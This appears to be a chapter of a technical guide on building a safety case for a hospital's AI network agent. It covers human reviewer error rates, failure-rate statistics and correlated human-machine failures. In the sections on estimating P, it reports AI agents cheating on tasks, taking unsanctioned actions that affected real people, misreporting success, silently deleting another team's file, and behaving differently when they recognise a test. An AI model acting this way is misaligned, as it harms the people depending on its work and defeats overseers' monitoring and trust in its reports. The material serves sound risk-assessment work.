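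The best-case figures come from German nuclear plants, where researchers compared reported errors with the number of times staff had performed each task. Staff selected the wrong control on a panel 7 times in 8,058 operations, and skipped a step 3 times in 3,067 frequently performed sequences. Both rates are close to 1 in 1,000. They may be too low, because the reporting system may have missed errors that staff quickly corrected.

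People are far more likely to make errors on tasks they rarely perform. The error rates for carrying out actions, many of them from the German plants, range from about 1 in 10,000 for simple, frequent tasks to 1 in 3 for extremely rare ones. This is worrying for the hospital, where approving a change is a frequent task but stopping a dangerous one might happen only a few times a year.

Turning such varied data into the weights and base rates of IDHEAS-ECA took a lot of judgment. According to Xing and colleagues, NRC staff combined the data by hand in 2019, averaging where they had several results and using engineering judgment where they had few. Some weights are placeholders. NRC assigns 1.1 when there is qualitative evidence that a condition causes errors but no measurement, and 1.2 when measurements exist but nobody can convert them into error rates. All the weights for inadequate staffing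 are 1.1, including the one for a decisionmaker who lacks the necessary knowledge, so that weight is not evidence that lack of knowledge raises the error rate by only 10%.

### Data from simulators

Nuclear operators train regularly on full-size simulators of their control rooms, which gives researchers a better source of data. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes two systems for collecting it.

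SACADA, the American system, divides a training scenario into tasks for the crew to complete. A steam generator leak, for example, might involve 14 tasks, from reporting the alarms to stopping the emergency injection of water. Plant staff record whether the crew performed each task satisfactorily and under what conditions. Xing and colleagues report that in SACADA's "anomaly" scenarios, crews performed unsatisfactorily in 8 of 69 diagnosis tasks (12%) and 1 of 92 decision tasks (1%). This suggests that understanding an odd situation is harder than deciding what to do about it, though a single failed decision is weak evidence.

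In HuREX, the Korean system, specialists review videos and logs of training sessions and divide the work into much smaller units, such as checking one reading or moving to the next step of a procedure. Data from simulators of a single reactor type fill about 45,000 rows, each recording whether the operator succeeded. HuREX classifies errors as omissions or commissions, and the hospital's own logs should make the same distinction if the hospital wants to estimate W.

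Even data on this scale are sparse for specific conditions. SACADA's categories allow between 60,000 and 3 million combinations of conditions for each type of mental task, so most combinations have few observations or none. Analysts therefore have to pool results from similar situations. Kim and colleagues describe one approach that judges similarity by testing whether the distributions of error rates overlap, and another that relies on expert judgment.

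### An estimate for the engineer

An analyst can use IDHEAS-ECA to make a first estimate of the engineer's miss rate. The table lists the assumptions and the corresponding values from the NRC. The first three rows are base rates and the next three are weights.

| Assumption | Detection | Understanding | Decisionmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing flags the danger, so the engineer must search for it | 0.05 | – | – |
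| Engineers have trained for dangerous changes but seldom see one | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Some relevant information is hard to get at | – | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Nobody checks the engineer's work | × 10 | × 1.1 | × 1.1 |
| Interruptions are moderate | × 2.8 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| The engineer feels short of time | × 2 | × 2 | × 1.15 |
| **Resulting error probability** | **0.65** | **0.04** | **0.03** |

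For detection, multiplying the combined base rate of about 0.051 by the total weight of 12.8 gives a failure probability of 0.65. The chance of clicking the wrong button is only about 0.001 if the analyst treats clicking as a routine action. The calculation assumes that no other team takes part, the agent waits for an answer, nobody corrects a mistaken approval later, and the change is simple to understand once the engineer has spotted the danger. Under these assumptions, the engineer would miss about 67% of dangerous changes.

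This estimate is not far from the 86% that Anthropic's testers approved, but the similarity proves little because an analyst who knew the experimental result could easily have chosen assumptions that gave a similar figure.

Two competent people could use the same method on the same job and get estimates that differ by almost a factor of three because they disagree about one row of a table. That row gives a weight of 10 when nobody checks the engineer's work. But another analyst might argue that the engineer's work is itself the check, because the agent did the original work. Without the weight, the miss rate falls from 67% to 24%. Applying the weight seems better to me, but only as a matter of definition.

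 The failure event is an error by the engineer, whose own work goes unchecked.

Having software highlight the dangerous line would help even more. The miss rate would fall from 67% to about 8%, even with nobody checking the engineer, because the base rate of 0.05 for an unprompted search would no longer apply. But this holds only for dangers that the software recognises. The engineer would still have to search for any others unaided, and might search less carefully because nothing is highlighted.

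IDHEAS-ECA is less helpful for estimating W, because its tables have no entry for deciding to "correct" something that was already right. The German data suggest a rough lower limit on W for engineers who edit changes. If an engineer edits one good change in ten and one edit in 1,000 goes wrong, W is 1 in 10,000. Even this is slightly too high for the very reliable agent in the earlier example, whose reviewer could spoil no more than one good change in 11,000. An engineer who can only approve or reject has fewer ways to do harm, although rejecting an urgent security fix could still cause an outage.

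### Testing the methods against real crews

Two large studies compared analysts' predictions with the performance of real operating crews. The first, described in NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), involved organisations from ten countries and tested fourteen crews in a research simulator in Halden, Norway. The analysts used several methods, including HEART, SPAR-H and variants of THERP. The second study tested four crews in the simulator of an American plant. Not every crew provided data for every event. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) brings together the results of both studies.

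The scenarios included simple accidents, much like those in routine training, and versions with extra faults. The extra faults often made a large difference:

| Task | Complication | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Shut off a partly open valve (International) | Indicator wrongly showed "closed" | 7 of 7 |
| Shut off the same valve (International) | None; indicator showed "open" | 0 of 7 |
| Isolate a leaking steam generator (International) | Steam line break and failed radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
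| Isolate a leaking steam generator (International) | None | 1 of 14 |
| Start emergency cooling in time (International) | Two water-level gauges stuck too high | 7 of 10 |
| Start emergency cooling in time (International) | None | 0 of 10 |
| Protect the reactor pumps' seals (US) | Alarms from an unrelated fault | 4 of 4 |
| Isolate a leaking steam generator (US) | None | 0 of 3 |

The valve is the most relevant case for the hospital. Every crew with a correct indicator shut the valve in time, and no crew with a false one did. An engineer who relies on the agent's own description of a change could be in the same position as the crews with the false indicator.

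The analysts disagreed widely about how likely each failure was. In the International study, even after the researchers set aside the highest and lowest estimates, the rest differed by a factor of about 30 to 100 for the steam generator scenarios and about 10 for the cooling scenarios. The analysts had seen the crews' results in the earlier scenarios before they estimated the cooling ones, so the closer agreement may not reflect better methods. In the US study, estimates for most events differed by a factor of about 10 to 30. Estimates for the simple steam generator leak differed by a factor of about 1,000, even though all the teams agreed that it was the easiest event.

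The choice of method explains only part of this. In the US study, two or three teams used each method, and teams using SPAR-H seemed to agree with each other less than teams using some of the other methods. Some of the differences had mundane causes. For the simple leak, two teams made no allowance for crews correcting their own errors, and one of them also misunderstood the definition of a different event. The study had too few teams to settle which method is most consistent.

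Many analysts also underestimated how often crews would fail in the hardest events, giving probabilities below the plausible range that the researchers calculated from the crews' results. Some analyses gave similar failure probabilities to events that most crews failed and events that no crew failed. Multiplying every estimate in a safety case by a standard factor can't fix these errors, because no method's estimates were consistently too high or too low.

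The crews' results are uncertain too. When no crew failed, the plausible range for the failure probability spanned about three orders of magnitude, so the studies provide little evidence of whether predictions for easy events were right. The definitions of failure were often stricter than in an ordinary risk assessment, and several crews that "failed" later completed the task and brought the accident under control, so the results don't show that real reactor crews fail half the time. The evidence that analysts disagree is much stronger, since it doesn't depend on how many crews took part.

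The crews also moved through the procedures at different speeds, took different routes, and divided the work differently. According to *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, most analyses don't cover differences in how teams function, even though these were an important cause of differences in performance. An analysis of "the engineer" could miss the same kind of differences if the hospital has a dozen engineers.

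### Turning disagreement into an error factor

A safety case can express the analysts' disagreement as an error factor. If their estimates follow a lognormal distribution, and the lowest and highest roughly mark its 5th and 95th percentiles, then:

EF = √(highest estimate ÷ lowest estimate)

A spread of one order of magnitude gives an error factor of about 3, two orders give 10, and three give about 32. These figures may be too small for the International study, which left out the two most extreme estimates for each event. If 14 analysts each make an estimate and the second highest is 100 times the second lowest, the error factor is more likely to be about 23 than 10.

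Differences between engineers add to the uncertainty about any one engineer's failure rate. With an error factor of 10 for the analysts and 3 for the engineers, the earlier rule for independent lognormal quantities gives a combined factor of about 13. This wider range doesn't correct for the tendency to underestimate failure rates on hard tasks, which shifts the whole range instead of widening it.

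An error factor of 10 can't apply directly to a miss rate of 67%, because the upper limit would be 670%. One solution is to apply it to the odds (the chance of a miss divided by the chance of a catch). This keeps the result below 100% and makes almost no difference for small probabilities. The odds for a 67% miss rate are about 2 to 1, and dividing and multiplying them by 10 gives a range of about 17% to 95%. For the analyst who estimated 24%, the range is about 3% to 76%.

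Ranges this wide can't support much of a claim, but a drill can narrow them quickly. Kim and colleagues give a formula that one group of researchers used to combine earlier estimates with SACADA data:

new estimate = (old estimate × weight + failures) ÷ (weight + trials)

The weight is the number of trials the analyst thinks the old estimate is worth. Suppose the hospital gives its estimate a weight of 10, then plants 100 dangerous changes among ordinary ones, and its engineers miss 30. The analyst who started at 67% arrives at about 33%, and the one who started at 24% arrives at about 29%, so the gap between them shrinks from 43 percentage points to about 4. The hospital should still allow for differences between its engineers, and the planted changes need to be as hard to spot as real ones.

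### What carries over from control rooms

The NRC describes IDHEAS-ECA as "technology neutral" and suitable for any engineering system in which people have a role. That is reasonable for the steps of the analysis and the five functions, which apply to an engineer reading a proposed change as well as to an operator reading a gauge. It is less reasonable for the probabilities, because a reactor crew and a reviewer of AI actions work under very different conditions.

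Reactor operators hold licences and regularly requalify on simulators, but a hospital engineer may never have practised reviewing an AI agent. The NRC gives a weight of 3 for understanding and decisionmaking when people have had too little training and no qualifying exam. The estimate above leaves out that weight. The hospital could justify this by training and testing its engineers, perhaps with the same planted changes it uses to measure them.

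Control-room crews also have detailed emergency procedures. HuREX depends on these so heavily that its analysts count on an action outside them only if there is proof that operators have trained for it. Many reviewers have only approve and reject buttons. In IDHEAS-ECA, the weight is 30 if nobody has told people to seek confirmation when their information may be misleading. For the engineer, this weight would raise the chance of misunderstanding a dangerous change from about 4% to 47%. A short written rule, such as checking the actual commands and not just the agent's summary, might therefore be well worth having.

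Procedures have limits, however. In the scenario with the stuck gauges, the instructions were to start emergency cooling below a certain water level, but the gauges would never show that level. In both studies, some operators followed procedures exactly even when this worked against goals they understood well. An engineer with a checklist could similarly approve an obviously harmful change that passes every item.

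The number of decisions also differs greatly. A reactor crew in an emergency usually knows from the alarms that something is wrong. An engineer might approve 200 changes in a day, almost all of them harmless, and has to notice the exception without an alarm. Multiplying a human error probability (HEP) by 200 gives the right expected number of errors per day only if the engineer is as careful with the last request as with the first. Fatigue and automation bias could easily make the engineer less careful as the day goes on.

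The crews' familiarity with their equipment may be the least transferable part. Kim and colleagues assume that HuREX data apply only where the procedures and interface match those in the simulator, and call for a separate analysis of any differences. A reactor's controls can stay the same for years, but a hospital's agent might change every few months, and each version could make mistakes that the hospital's engineers have never seen. A drill based on the old agent's mistakes would then measure how well the engineers catch errors the new agent no longer makes.

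## Estimating how often the AI will fail

The safety case also needs P, the rate at which the agent itself proposes dangerous changes. In one way, P is easier to estimate than anything about the engineer, because the hospital can run the agent on thousands of test changes over a weekend. But the estimate should meet the same standard, with a defined task, a count of the opportunities for error, and a stated uncertainty. An average score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) provides none of these for the hospital's network.

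### Deciding what to count

Pan and colleagues say that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. The hospital might define a dangerous change as one that would interrupt a clinical system if it took effect as proposed. The operating conditions would include the kinds of request, the model's version, instructions and permissions, and any automated checks.

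The hospital also has to choose a unit of exposure, meaning what counts as one opportunity to fail. If one in 4,000 of the agent's tool calls is dangerous and each change takes 40 calls, about 1% of changes are dangerous. Only the rate per change can go into the formula for R, because Q and W are also rates per change.

Published rates of AI misbehaviour vary widely with how they are measured. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts at cybersecurity tasks by 22 models for cheating, such as searching the internet for the published answer. It found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts under the ordinary instructions. One earlier audit had found it in 3.4% of successful attempts, and another in 0.3% of all logs. Because the audits covered different models and did not all use the same denominator, none of these figures can be treated as a general cheating rate.

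Even a clear count from a real test may not apply elsewhere. Two studies give failure rates, but neither rate is an estimate of P for a hospital network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times. In nine runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model had internet access and instructions to break into something, and its cyber safeguards were switched off. In ordinary programming work, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misreporting of success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions.

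Evaluators will also miss some failures. AISI treats its figures for cheating as lower bounds because its automated detector may overlook cases. If the hospital's specialists recognise only 80% of the dangerous changes in a test, 8 recorded failures probably mean there were about 10.

### What failure-free tests prove

Suppose the agent gets through n independent test changes without proposing a dangerous one. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for n gives the number of tests that supports a rate below p with 95% confidence:

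n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The hospital needs about 3,000 clean tests to support a limit of one dangerous change in 1,000, and about 30,000 for a limit of one in 10,000. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the same calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without one to support the claim that it is as safe.

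This means that a clean record would have at most a 5% chance if the rate were above the limit, not that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below it. A vendor that submitted 20 agents, each slightly worse than the limit, could expect one of them to pass.

A single failure raises the number of trials required from 3/p to about 4.7/p, and a second raises it to 6.3/p, so the hospital should decide in advance how it will treat failures. If it adjusts the agent's instructions and restarts the test after each one, it may eventually get a run without failures by luck, so the safety case should also report the earlier attempts.

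The tests' independence matters as much as their number. Suppose the hospital makes 3,000 tests by writing 100 versions of each of 30 typical requests, with different names and addresses. An agent that handles one version correctly will probably handle the other 99 correctly too. In the worst case, the hospital has only 30 independent tests, which support a limit of about 10% instead of 0.1%.

### Adding what the hospital already knows

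The hospital may need fewer than three thousand tests if it already has good reason to trust the agent. Bayesian inference can take that reason into account. The analyst describes their initial beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. But when the tests produce few or no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, and few analysts could defend every detail of their prior.

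Zhao and colleagues use a more cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference. The analyst states only the beliefs they can justify, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000". Many priors fit that statement. The method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim, so an unintended optimistic assumption cannot raise that confidence.

Let θ be the analyst's confidence, before testing, that the failure rate is no higher than a goal ε, and let p be the limit the hospital wants to claim. After n clean tests, the most pessimistic prior places probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above p. The confidence that the rate is below p is then:

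confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.001, the hospital reaches 95% confidence after about 830 clean tests, far fewer than 3,000. With θ = 0.1, it needs about 5,700. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the self-driving cars must drive 69 million miles given strong prior confidence that they meet a goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million given weak confidence.

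The method is conservative about everything except θ, and an analyst who starts with 95% confidence needs no tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, later proved as good as expected. They also suggest using simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify by conventional means. The hospital could do this with an ordinary program that blocks any change to the part of the network that carries ward monitors. The agent itself may be only a few months old, so there is hardly any history to justify a θ of 90%.

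The hospital can't claim a limit lower than ε, however many tests it runs without a failure, because the stated belief allows a rate of exactly one in 10,000 and gives no reason to expect a lower one.

A failure also greatly increases the number of tests this method requires. If the lowest believable rate is one in a million, a single dangerous change raises the total in the hospital's example from 830 tests to about 7,700. The increase is so large because the most pessimistic prior is now one in which a good agent would be nearly perfect. Such an agent would almost never have produced the failure, so the failure is strong evidence that the agent is a bad one.

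### Why falling takeover rates prove little

Companies testing self-driving cars also record how often a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues consider projecting a falling trend into the future useful for planning, but advise against basing safety decisions directly on these projections.

A takeover rate depends on the driver as well as the car. The hospital would have the same problem if it judged its agent by how often engineers rejected changes. Suppose the agent always proposes 100 dangerous changes in every 10,000. Engineers who caught dangerous changes at the rate of Anthropic's testers would stop about 17 of the 100 early in a session, but only about 5 after 50 or more requests. The number stopped would fall by about 70%, even though the agent was as dangerous as before.

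The trend can mislead in the other direction too, because cautious people often take over when nothing would have gone wrong. A company could cut its takeovers by telling drivers to wait longer. To use the trend in a safety case, the company would have to show how takeovers relate to accidents and that this relationship will stay the same.

### Measuring more than the average

Two agents with the same average failure rate can behave very differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) proposes twelve measures, in four groups, to capture these differences. It tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all of which now have successors.

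The models worked on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agents' tools fail.

| Group | What it measures | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, take similar steps and cost the same | Results varied between runs for all models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones |
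| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faults, new formats and rewording | Most models coped well with faults and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures | The match improved noticeably, but the separation improved only on τ-bench |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Recent models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare |

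Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The overall score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. For the hospital, the drop in rule violations may well matter more than the nearly flat overall score, because the violation rate is the closest of these measures to P.

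"Predictability" here means how well an agent can predict when it is likely to fail, as in Pan and colleagues' work. An agent that causes harm in almost exactly 1% of changes every month could score badly on this measure, even though the hospital could forecast the yearly total very well.

Consistency scores also need careful interpretation. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues calculate (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, while one that always fails scores a perfect 1. Consistent failure is at least easy to find in testing, whereas a hospital that tests each request once has about an 80% chance of missing a dangerous change that appears in one run out of five.

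These tests are also too small to establish a low failure rate. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs. Even if an agent broke no rules in any of them, the 3/p rule would only support an upper limit of about 2% on its failure rate, or about 11% if repeated runs of the same task add no evidence.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for autonomous agents than for assistants, because a person who reviews an assistant's output can catch its failures. That is sensible if the person catches most of them. If the reviewer misses 86%, as in Anthropic's experiment, the agent would need to be nearly as reliable with a reviewer as without one.

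### Why a measured rate can be a poor forecast

An AI's failure rate can change when its inputs change. Suppose a hospital's AI agent makes a dangerous change on 0.5% of routine requests and 5% of firewall requests. If a tenth of the test requests involve firewalls, the measured rate is just under 1%. If the hospital then replaces its firewalls and the share of firewall requests rises to 40%, the rate becomes 2.3%, although the agent hasn't changed. The hospital can correct for this if it records the type of each request.

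Small changes to the agent's instructions can also have large effects. Kouremetis gave models increasingly explicit warnings not to cheat. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% of attempts, but the warnings made four models cheat more often. So anyone who adds a sensible-looking safety rule to the hospital agent's instructions should repeat the tests.

**Model updates.** Pan and colleagues recommend retesting whatever a change of model, tool or workflow might affect, because the old evidence may no longer apply. Zhao and colleagues provide a way to calculate how much of that evidence still counts, based on how confident the analyst is that the new version is no worse than the old one. In the hospital's example with θ = 0.9, suppose the old version passed 830 tests without a failure. An analyst who is 99% confident in the update needs about 240 failure-free tests of the new version to claim the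 same limit, about 710 fewer than if nobody had tested the old one. An analyst who is 80% confident needs about 2,190, only about 140 fewer.

Confidence of 99% would be hard to justify, given how much current models differ. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, scored as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. A hospital would count the equivalent as a dangerous change.

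InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released six days earlier, in 18.6%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so a general error rate for "AI agents" would be almost useless in a safety case. The ranking is more useful, but it is based on only 25 scenarios, which Gray Swan did not design to match a hospital's work.

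**Faults shared by all copies.** A vendor may point out that 100 hospitals have used its agent for a year without an outage. This is good evidence about the situations those hospitals have met. But if every copy misreads the settings of a firewall model that none of those hospitals has bought, the fault will not appear in their combined record, however many hospitals contributed to it. The hospital should therefore ask how varied the vendor's record is, as well as how long.

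In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. This affects P if the hospital relies on an automated monitor to block dangerous changes, because a block rate measured on one model may overstate the rate for the next. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in real use. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

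A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's analysis linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. But cheema complains that the company says little or nothing about whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

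The limited evidence points in both directions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. peralice spent a couple of days on this, used a single task, and calls the result very tentative. If the AI at the hospital behaved like Fable 5.2, a test that was obviously a test would underestimate P by a factor of about five.

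*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found instead that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Just telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. Test results could therefore overstate or understate a model's safety, so a safety case has to widen its range of estimated failure rates in both directions.

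### An error factor for P

Suppose the hospital runs its agent five times on each of 200 past requests, and specialists judge 10 of the 1,000 proposed changes dangerous.

A simple way to turn this record into an error factor uses the Jeffreys prior, which Zhao and colleagues note that regulatory guidance suggests. It amounts to adding half a failure and half a success to the record. For rare failures, the resulting error factor depends almost entirely on how many failures the hospital observes:

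| Failures observed | Error factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

If the AI has never failed a test, the error factor is 8.4 whether it has passed 1,000 tests or 100,000, although the estimated failure rate is a hundred times lower after 100,000. That factor comes mostly from the choice of prior, a weakness that conservative Bayesian inference avoids.

The agent is likely to repeat its mistakes when it gets the same request again. If the correlation between runs of the same request is 0.5, five runs give as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent runs. The record is then equivalent to about 3.3 failures in 333 independent tests. The median estimate of P is about 1%, with an error factor of 2.1, whereas ten failures in independent runs would give an error factor of 1.6.

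The engineers' drill, in which they missed 30 of 100 planted changes, gives a comparable figure for Q. For a miss rate that high, the factor has to apply to the odds. The small number of tests alone then gives a factor of 1.4, which is lower than the agent's because the engineers failed more often. Both estimates also need allowances for everything the tests could not measure:

| Source of uncertainty | Agent (P) | Engineers (Q) |
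|---|---|---|
| Limited test record | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Differences between individuals | 1 | 3 |
| Tests unlike real work | 3 | 3 |
| Different behaviour under test | 5 | 2 |
| **Combined error factor** | **about 8** | **about 6** |

Combining the factors with the earlier rule for independent lognormal quantities gives a range of about 0.13% to 8.5% for P and 7% to 71% for Q. Only the first row comes from the hospital's data. The agent's factor of 5 is taken from the shift in Fable 5.2's behaviour on one task, and the engineers' factor of 2 assumes that people who suspect a drill are somewhat more careful. If the engineers also had a factor of 5, their combined factor would be nearly 10, and the agent would be more predictable than they are.

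The hospital can reduce the agent's factor by running a "shadow" trial, in which the agent proposes changes for live requests but doesn't apply them, and engineers do the work as usual. The requests are then real and contain no sign of a test, though the agent might notice that its changes never take effect. If the trial produced the same record and justified cutting each of the last two allowances to 1.5, the combined factor would fall from about 8 to 2.6, and the range for P would narrow to about 0.4% to 2.7%.

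## Measuring how human and AI fail together

The hospital now has a range for how often its agent proposes dangerous changes (P) and another for how often its engineers miss them (Q). Multiplying the two correctly estimates how often a dangerous change gets through only if Q describes the changes this particular agent gets wrong. A miss rate measured on other changes can be far too low, because requests that confuse an AI may also be hard for a person to check.

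### When both find the same cases hard

Take the agent that makes a dangerous change on 0.5% of routine requests and 5% of firewall requests, where firewall requests are a tenth of the total. Suppose engineers miss 10% of dangerous routine changes and 60% of dangerous firewall changes. If the hospital's drill has the same nine-to-one mix as the requests, it will show an average miss rate of 15%. Multiplying this by the agent's average rate of dangerous changes, 0.95%, predicts about 14 harmful changes per 10,000 requests, but the true figure is about 35.

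The prediction is too low because firewalls account for more than half of the agent's dangerous changes. On those changes as a whole, the engineers' miss rate is 36%. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the general formula:

chance that both fail = average P × average Q + cov(P, Q)

The covariance, cov(P, Q), is positive if the two rates tend to be high on the same cases. In the example it is about 0.20 percentage points, which is more than the product (0.14). A negative covariance means the agent tends to fail where engineers do well, which is what a hospital should want from a reviewer.

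Risk analysts often leave out the covariance. For instance, *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) applies a standard chemical-industry method that multiplies the failure probabilities of successive safeguards, including a 10% chance that an operator fails to respond to an alarm. Analysts who use this method must show that the safeguards, which it calls "independent protection layers", are in fact independent. Wen also uses a Bayesian network, which can represent dependence if someone supplies the conditional probabilities.

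### A model of the person and the machine

Strigini and his colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, which are breast X-rays. A specialist, called a reader, looks at the images and the marks and decides whether to call the patient back for tests. The hospital would have a similar arrangement if software highlighted dangerous lines in a change before an engineer approved it.

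They first considered a model in which the reader and the tool search separately, and the reader then judges whatever either of them found. In this model, a cancer goes unnoticed only if both overlook it. They rejected the model because nobody could be sure that readers kept searching separate from judging, or that the tool's marks didn't affect their judgment.

Their second model allows the tool to influence the reader in any way. For each type of case x:

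miss rate(x) = A(x) × [1 − M(x)] + B(x) × M(x)

Here M is the chance that the tool fails to mark the cancer, A is the reader's miss rate when the tool has marked it, and B is the reader's miss rate when it hasn't. The overall miss rate is the average across types, weighted by how common each type is. Strigini and colleagues illustrate the model with invented but realistic figures:

| | Share of cancers in trial | Share in practice | M | A | B |
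|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cancers | 80% | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult cancers | 20% | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

The overall miss rate is 23.5% in the trial and 18.9% in practice, although the readers and the tool are the same. The hospital could use the same method to correct its drill results for a different mix of requests.

The model also shows which improvements are worth making. Suppose the developers can make the tool fail a tenth as often on one type of cancer. Doing this for the easy cancers, which are nine times as common, only lowers the miss rate in practice from 18.9% to 18.7%. Doing it for the difficult ones lowers it to 17.1%. The easy cancers matter less because readers do almost as well on them without a correct mark. Writing t for the difference B − A, the overall miss rate is:

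average A + average M × average t + cov(M, t)

With the figures for practice, the first term is 16.6%, so even a perfect tool would leave that miss rate unless the readers improved. The covariance adds 1.4 percentage points, again more than the 0.9 from the product of the averages, because the tool fails most often on the cancers where readers most need it.

The quantity t does not measure the harm caused by the tool's failures. Some cancers in a "difficult" class may be nearly invisible to both readers and the tool, and this would produce a large t even if readers ignored the tool's marks completely. A and B may also change if people start to rely on a better tool, so the formula is safest for predicting the effect of small changes.

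### Two causes of shared failure

Strigini's group then analysed data from a British trial of one such tool. Fifty readers examined 180 sets of mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, once with the tool's marks and once without. The trial had found no significant difference in how many cancers the readers caught.

*The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) compared the tool's failures with those of readers who could not see its marks. In 2,994 readings of cancers, the readers missed 741 (24.7%), and the tool missed about 25%. If these failures had been independent, both would have failed in about 6.2% of readings, but both failed in 427 (14.3%). The readers missed 14% of the cancers that the tool got right and 57% of those it got wrong. The tool could not have influenced the readers, who worked without it, so the same cancers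 were probably hard for both.

If the readers had acted on every correct mark and otherwise decided as before, the tool would have cut their miss rate to 14.3%. They actually missed 24.2% of cancers with the tool, including 279 that it had marked correctly.

This small average effect may be the net result of larger effects in opposite directions. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the trial by the difficulty of the cancer and the skill of the reader, measured as the share of cancers a reader recalled minus the share of healthy patients they recalled. Among the 44 weaker readers, the tool raised the share of the 45 easier cancers they caught by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). Among the six strongest readers, it lowered the share of the 15 difficult cancers they caught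 by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7), from about 40% to 26%. Over the whole trial, these effects amount to roughly 32 extra catches by the weaker readers and 13 extra misses by the strongest.

The second result rests on only about 90 pairs of readings, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. They also ranked the readers by their performance without the tool, so some of the "strongest" may have done unusually well by chance and then returned to their usual level. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because the ranking was only weakly related to how many cancers a reader caught. Still, their analysis is better evidence that the effects vary than of how large the effects are. A hospital that assigns its best engineer to the hardest changes should at least check that its highlighting software helps that engineer too.

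A follow-up gives stronger evidence that a tool's failures can mislead people. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, of which the tool had missed 20. Twenty readers saw the cases with the tool's output and 19 others saw them without it. They caught these shares of the cancers:

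| What the tool did | Readers with the tool | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 52% | 68% |

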